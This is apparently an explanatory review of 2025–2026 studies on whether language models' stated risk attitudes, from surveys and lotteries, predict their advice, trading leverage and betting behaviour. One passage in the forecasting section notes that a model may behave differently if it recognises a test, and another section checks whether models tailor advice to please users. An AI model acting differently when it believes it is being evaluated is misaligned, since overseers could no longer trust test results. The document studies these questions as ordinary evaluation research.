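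In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) studied 547 people and 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They measured attitudes to risk with surveys and lotteries, then checked whether either measure predicted how the people and models handled real dilemmas.

### Surveys, price lists and dilemmas

The main survey was DOSPERT (Domain-Specific Risk-Taking), which psychologists developed for people. It lists 30 activities, such as taking a skydiving class, having an affair or voicing an unpopular opinion at work. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they are to do each one, and their score is the average rating. Fish and colleagues told the models to answer truthfully according to their own preferences, as if they could find themselves in each situation.

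For the lotteries, people filled in multiple price lists, a standard tool in experimental economics. Each row offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure amount that rises from row to row. In one list, the gamble is a 75% chance of $10 and the sure amount rises from $0 to $10 in steps of $1. Someone who gambles in every row up to $6 and takes the money from $7 onwards has a certainty equivalent between $6 and $7. The midpoint, $6.50, is $1 below the gamble's expected value. Each participant had a one-in-ten chance of a bonus based on their choice in a random row, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Models received each row as a separate question from a user asking which option to take.

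For the dilemmas, 254 participants each described two risky decisions from their own lives. One participant was considering paying to train for a new career and worried that failure would also affect their wife. The models wrote advice on each dilemma, and another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which of two replies was riskier. The models also rated pairs of replies, one from Grok 4.20, which tends to give bold advice, and one from GPT-5.6 Terra, which tends to be cautious. Each participant did only one of these tasks. The 254 rated replies to their own dilemmas, and the other 293 wrote advice for strangers.

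Models with higher survey scores both wrote and preferred riskier advice, but their lottery results predicted neither. People's survey scores predicted which advice they preferred but not the advice they wrote, and their lottery results also predicted neither. A bold person may sensibly tell a stranger to be careful, which could explain why the survey didn't predict the advice people wrote. Each person also wrote only four replies, so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

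Survey scores were more strongly related to preferred advice in models than in people. On a scale from −2 (a strong preference for the cautious reply) to 2 (a strong preference for the bold one), each extra survey point went with an increase of 0.53 in models and 0.17 in people. Survey scores explained 28% of the variation between models and under 2% of the variation between people. Part of this difference in explained variation comes from averaging, because each model rated replies to all 508 dilemmas while each person rated replies to only two.

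### Why small lotteries fail on models

With prizes of $10, many models treated the lotteries as arithmetic problems. Of the 29 models in the main analysis, 14 got the same score as a chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value and, in the one tie, takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $10. The lottery scores therefore did not distinguish these 14 models, although the models gave considerably different advice.

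A model that chooses this way may still be risk-averse. In expected utility theory, even a cautious person with ordinary savings values a $10 gamble at almost exactly its average payoff, and only large gambles give them much reason to depart from that average. Fish and colleagues found that they needed stakes of $1,000 or more before models' answers differed much. They used 20%, 50% and 80% chances of $1,000, and 1% chances of $10 million and $1 billion. Averaged over these five lotteries, the models' certainty equivalents were between 5% and 51% below expected value. There is no human comparison because prizes this large were too expensive to offer to people.

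Raising the stakes of the lotteries separated the models, but a model's result still didn't predict how risky its advice was. The dilemmas it advised on were not specifically about money, so results on large lotteries might still predict financial advice.

Three models illustrate how the measures can disagree:

| | Grok 4.20 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOSPERT score (average of the 29 models: 2.67) | 3.34 | 3.08 | 2.27 |
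| Likelihood of whitewater rafting at high water, 1 to 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Certainty equivalents in the large lotteries, relative to expected value | 13% below | 43% below | 42% below |
| 1% chance of $10 million, or a sure $30,000 | Gamble | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Riskiness of written advice (average: 0) | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Grok 4.20 favors risk in both the survey and the lotteries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is cautious in both. Claude Opus 5 is willing to go rafting with a guide and in good conditions, but it turns down the gamble because the user can't repeat it often enough for the average to matter. Someone who knew only the lottery results would expect Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to give similar advice. The difference between Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the written-advice scale means that Grok's reply would be riskier about 62% of the time, excluding ties.

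Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's survey score reflects openness to experience, while its lottery score reflects caution about money. But they got similar results when they used only the survey's financial questions, so the difference in subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The lottery questions came from a user seeking advice, so Claude may take risks for itself but be careful on behalf of users. However, its advice on the dilemmas was riskier than average, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Perhaps Claude responds to exact odds and amounts with a standard argument about one-off gambles that it doesn't apply to a dilemma about changing careers.

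### How far to trust the survey result

The survey result covers only the 29 of 54 models that passed the screening. To pass, a model had to answer at least 95% of a set of questions about risk correctly and give reasonably consistent answers when the researchers repeated a question. More capable models tended to be more consistent, but some recent ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5, still failed.

The 29 models are also not independent, because models from one developer resemble one another. Seven are Claude models, which scored high on the survey and preferred riskier advice than most. If we leave them out and refit the line to the published scores, the slope for preferred advice falls from 0.53 to 0.15. The variation explained falls from 28% to about 4% for preferred advice, and from about 15% to about 4% for written advice. These estimates are very uncertain with only 22 models left, but much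 of the survey's predictive power seems to come from distinguishing Claude models from the rest. It may not help much to predict which of two GPT models will give riskier advice.

A model's survey score has a small effect on the advice it would give a user. Fish and colleagues classified each reply by whether it recommended the riskier of two options. Each extra survey point raised the probability of that recommendation by 5.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about half a percentage point to nearly ten. The boldest and most cautious of the 29 models are 1.28 survey points apart, which implies a difference of about 6.5 percentage points in how often they recommend the riskier option.

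Fish and colleagues also looked for signs that models adjust their advice to please the user. An extra survey point for the dilemma's author raised the probability by 0.032 (standard error 0.024), which is not reliably different from zero or from the model's own effect of 0.051. The models never saw the survey answers of the people who wrote the dilemmas, so they could adapt only to whatever attitude the dilemma revealed.

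The judging adds some uncertainty too. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled one of two replies as riskier, or both as equally risky. Its labels matched the dilemma writers' 66% of the time, compared with 39% for guessing. Two other models used as judges ranked the 29 models in nearly the same order, but all three judges might make the same mistakes.

As a better test, Fish and colleagues tried the survey on seven newer models that played no part in the original analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed the screening, and the other five, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, loosely fitted the trend. This is encouraging, but results from five models by three developers can't rule out that the survey mainly reflects which developer made a model. The relationship was stronger when models reasoned for longer, and at the lowest reasoning setting the survey did not reliably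 predict the advice that models wrote.

In both the lotteries and the dilemmas, the model advises a user. An adviser can recommend a risk without bearing any of it, so none of these tasks shows what a model would do when acting for itself.

### When preferences predict advice but not effort

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared how a model's preferences affect its advice with how they affect its work. They asked five leading models, which they do not name, to choose one from every pair of 72 potential donation recipients and to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods produced almost the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

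The researchers then used these preferences to predict behaviour in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the model's preferences |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models |
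| Answering quiz questions to win money for an entity | More accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear effect in two |
| Completing longer tasks with tools to benefit an entity | No detectable effect in any model |

The correlations for advice are strong, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. Where preferences did improve quiz answers, the effect was tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred.

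For the longer tasks, the researchers compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities, so they could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Still, the results agree with *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, in which models did no better work for rewards they ranked highly. Training to be helpful may outweigh a model's preferences when it has a task to complete. Slama and colleagues also suggest that the preferences may be learned associations that are strong enough to decide a choice between two names but too weak to affect effort.

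### The gap between stated values and actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that models endorse with the actions they select. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to create 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 values, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models first stated whether they agreed with each value in each setting, then chose between the two actions in a separate task.

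Shen and colleagues measured the match with an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Here it combines how often a model that disagreed with a value also chose the action against it with how often a model that chose the action against a value had disagreed with it. The scores ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers call the gaps alarming.

However, only 14% to 19% of each model's choices contradicted its stated view. The F1 scores are low partly because they ignore the many cases in which a model both agreed with a value and acted on it. Stated views and choices matched more than 80% of the time, but they would match 68% of the time even if a model disagreed with a random 20% of values in each task. The stated views therefore predict the choices better than chance, but far from perfectly.

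Some of the contradictions are also debatable. In the context of work in India, one model disagreed with the value "social power", then chose an action described as making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. Many managers who dislike dominating people would choose the same. Each "action" was only a description that the model picked from a pair, and Mahajan and colleagues argue that such forced choices can affect the apparent gap between stated values and choices.

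Personality questionnaires have generally done worse. *The Personality Illusion* found that models' descriptions of their own traits did not reliably predict their behaviour, and that giving a model a persona changed the descriptions much more than the behaviour. Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality sometimes correlated negatively with behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a 300-item questionnaire around things that models do, gave it to 25 models and found that it didn't predict their behaviour either. The mismatch between human traits and language models is therefore not the only reason that questionnaires fail.

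Answers to questions about a particular behaviour seem to match that behaviour better than broad personality traits do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found this in a comparison of 11 models on four tasks, especially when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. But a model that has just written that it will cooperate may do so only because that is consistent with what it wrote. A questionnaire is more useful if it predicts behaviour in a new conversation, as the surveys in the study by Fish and colleagues did to some extent.

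DOSPERT may have succeeded because it measures attitudes to risk rather than personality in general, and because the behavior it predicted was also mostly verbal. Ranking models from cautious to bold is also easier than what many other tests are used for. A survey can produce that ranking even if it can't predict which dilemmas will make a particular model bold.

### Agents that trade and bet

Describing a risk attitude in a trading model's prompt is an unreliable way to control how much it risks. In a pilot study with simulated investors, *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) varied only the risk profile in the prompt, using five levels from tolerant to averse. Orders generally got smaller as the profiles became more cautious, but in five of six combinations of method and investor type, they got larger at one or more steps. In one case, the average order rose from 0.26% to 2.10%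 of wealth between the two most cautious profiles.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* contains the largest record of trading outside such simulations. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) built the two systems it describes. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The second runs hundreds of agents that trade with borrowed money. Most use imaginary accounts of $10,000 at live prices, though a few users have put in real money.

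The second system gives the clearest evidence about risk. Its agents choose their leverage, which is the size of a position relative to the money behind it. At five times leverage, $1,000 supports a $5,000 position, and a 20% fall in price wipes out the $1,000. Users set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step up raised leverage by 0.425 on average. When users named a leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely.

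The agents did not adjust their leverage to the volatility of the asset. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 positions into six groups by the asset's recent volatility. Volatility was 5.7 times higher in the top group than in the bottom one, but the median leverage was five in every group. The share of positions that were liquidated, meaning that the system closed them because the money behind them was nearly gone, rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. An investor who dislikes variance would take smaller positions in volatile assets unless they offered much higher returns. Buchanan and Foster found that the models in their study were averse to variance when the prompt stated the variance of each portfolio. The two studies used different models, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about predicting an agent's trades from its answers about portfolios.

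In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, agents stated how far the price would have to move to trigger liquidation. They chose the same leverage as agents that didn't state this, and those positions were liquidated more often (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents mention the risk of liquidation when they are already trading aggressively, so the statement probably doesn't cause the losses.

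The settings therefore predicted how much an agent would borrow, but its choice of asset was often unpredictable. When the researchers replayed the same situation several times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen 3.7 models changed theirs in about 90% to 95%. These changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the decisions, but they make any single trade hard to forecast.

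Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, tested a longer series of decisions. Agents bet an imaginary bankroll on a season of English football at real bookmakers' odds, and their instructions were to maximise its long-term growth. The best strategy for that goal is the Kelly rule, which is equivalent to maximising expected utility with logarithmic utility. If a bet wins with probability p and pays r pounds of profit for each pound staked, the rule is to stake the fraction

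f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

of the bankroll. With a 50% chance of winning and a profit of £1.20 per pound, the agent should stake about 8%.

Nearly every model discussed this rule, but in 9 of 25 runs the agent used no principled method for sizing bets. In 7 runs, the agent wrote code for the rule but never used it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version that staked only a quarter of the recommended amount, for safety. After repeated errors in using its tools, it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining bankroll on a single match. Someone who saw only the bets would infer an extreme love of risk, even though the code suggested caution. All five models lost money on average, and in 6 of the 25 runs the agent lost everything.

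In both studies, it is hard to infer a model's own attitude to risk from its behaviour, because users' settings largely determined leverage in one and the instructions supplied the utility function in the other. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know those settings and instructions, and how reliably the agent carries out its plans.

### Forecasting one choice

Suppose a user with $40,000 in savings is thinking of lending $20,000 to a friend who is opening a restaurant, and we want to predict whether Claude Opus 5 will advise her to do it. If we have her exact message, the best method is to give it to the model 20 times and count how often it advises her to make the loan. We need a forecast only if we don't know how she will describe the problem.

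The survey provides a starting point. With the average human score of 3.03 for the user and 3.08 for Claude Opus 5, the equation of Fish and colleagues gives the probability of recommending the riskier option as

P = 0.233 + 0.032 × 3.03 + 0.051 × 3.08 ≈ 0.49.

The survey gives 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it barely separates the two models. The figure is also an average over every kind of dilemma, and models may be much more cautious about lending to friends than about changing careers.

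The next step is to measure the model's advice on similar cases. We could write 20 messages about lending money to friends or relatives, varying the amount, the user's savings and the borrower's experience. They should read like real requests, with personal details and no stated odds, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. We would run each message ten times in new conversations, with the same model version, system instructions and reasoning level as the user will have. Adding messages is more useful than adding runs, because repeating a message only measures how the model responds to that message. We should decide in advance how to count a reply that recommends lending a smaller amount.

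Suppose that 25% of the replies recommend the loan. We can combine this with the survey estimate by treating the survey as if it were worth four messages:

(4 × 0.49 + 20 × 0.25) / (4 + 20) = 0.29.

The weight of four is a judgement, but the choice makes little difference here, since a weight of ten would give 0.33. The calculation excludes the large lotteries because they didn't predict advice in the study by Fish and colleagues.

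If we treat each message as a single yes-or-no observation, the true share of such messages for which the model recommends lending is probably between about 15% and 45%. Our forecast for this user is still 29%, so we expect the model to tell her to lend the money about three times in ten. If the model recommends loans to experienced restaurateurs far more often than to beginners, learning how experienced the friend is will improve the forecast more than another personality test would. Before relying on the method, we should test it on new messages and check that it predicts better than always forecasting 49%.

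The forecast would be much less reliable if Claude Opus 5 controlled the user's bank account and could make the loan itself. We would need to repeat the test in a simulated account with the same tools, instructions and spending limits, and count payments instead of recommendations. If the real account requires her approval for any payment above $1,000, that rule will be a better predictor of whether the $20,000 leaves her account than the model's survey score.
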